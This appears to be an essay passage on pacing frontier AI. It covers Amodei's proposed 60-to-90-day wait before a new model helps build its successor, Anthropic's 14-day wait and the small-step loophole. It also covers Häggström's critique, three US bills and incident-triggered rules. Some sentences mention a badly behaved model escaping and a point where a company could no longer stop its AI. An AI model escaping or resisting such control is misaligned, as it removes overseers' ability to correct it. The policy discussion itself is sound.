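The newest proposals aim to limit how fast AI improves. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace the frontier. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified capability level. A limit of this kind still needs a capability threshold, but it delays developers from crossing the threshold rather than banning them from it permanently.

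On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but called for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Amodei takes a version of the continuum view, describing self-improvement as a spectrum from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding (quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström, 2026). He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach the far end, so he wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes".

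The line Amodei suggests is a waiting period. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment.

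The effect of a wait depends on what researchers do in the meantime. They might stop work entirely, or carry on with the previous model. The table assumes that each model makes research 30% faster than the one before, and that each helps to build the next:

| Wait | Delay per model if research stops | Delay per model if researchers use the previous model | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
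| 14 days | 14 days | 3 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 21 days | 4 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would hardly slow Anthropic down. If research accelerated until a new generation could appear every four days, the same wait would slow it considerably, as the last column shows. Because a fixed wait holds back fast progress more than slow progress, it protects against an intelligence explosion even if nobody knows whether r, the strength of the feedback from better software to faster research, is above 1.

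A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule required a wait only after an improvement of at least 10%, eight improvements of 9% each would roughly double a model's ability without one. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The regulator would still need a way to measure whether a model is 10% better, and there is no agreed scale for that.

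Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that there will be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If research halts completely during each wait, the waits give people 84 more days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would give them 12 to 18 months, which is a more serious delay.

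Häggström also compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down. This is a strong argument if the edge is close and the driver learns nothing on the way. Slowing down is more useful if people use the extra time well. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The repairs don't show that the next model will be safe, but they make it harder for a badly behaved model to escape.

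### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

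The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating a continuous risk. According to Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Three House members published the outline on 19 November, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline also includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

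Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current rate, agents' task horizons would double five times by then, from about a working week to about eight months of work. A law that limits growth would then start from a much higher level than the one that worried its sponsors.

### Who can force a stop?

People who want firm red lines object to all these schemes because a company under a gradual rule can always add another safeguard, write another report or wait another fortnight, so the rule never forces it to stop. The people who judge whether the company has done enough often have an interest in carrying on. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days, but his own company, which has to keep up with its competitors, chose 14.

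This approach assumes, as Amodei does, that careful choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the assumption is false, there may be no acceptable level of risk for gradual rules to maintain.

Lawmakers can answer part of this complaint by adding triggers to gradual rules. Britain's nuclear regulator has operators keep improving safety across a wide middle range of risk, and sets an upper limit they may not exceed. Amodei's proposals include capability thresholds beyond which models could not be trained or deployed unless safety had improved to match. A law could also make permissions expire unless an outside reviewer renews them, so an agent would have to stop if the reviewer was unsure or late. Or it could double the waiting period after every serious incident.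 Three incidents would turn a 60-day wait into 480 days, and no executive would have to decide to pause. Companies would then have more reason to hide incidents, so such a law would also need inspectors.

All of these rules, with or without triggers, need someone to draw a line:

| Rule | Where someone has to draw a line | Who would draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The tolerable probability and size of a harm | Ideally regulators, according to Koessler and colleagues |
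| EU tiers | The boundaries between tiers | Each company |
| Risk reports | The difference between "very low" and "low" | The company, with comments from reviewers |
| Safeguards tied to permissions | The permissions that need approval | Whoever deploys the agent |
| Warning levels | How many incidents count as widespread | Whoever does the monitoring |
| Waiting period | The number of days, and which models count | Anthropic for its own wait, lawmakers and an agency for a legal one |

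People can argue openly about whether 60 days is too short, and change the number when they learn more, without first agreeing on where the danger begins.

But a rule that is easy to change is also easy to weaken, especially when competition is fierce. Lawmakers could make tightening easier than loosening, for instance by letting a regulator lengthen a wait immediately but shorten it only after public notice and an outside review. Amodei's legislative proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is still an experiment, which the company may extend but can also end when it likes.
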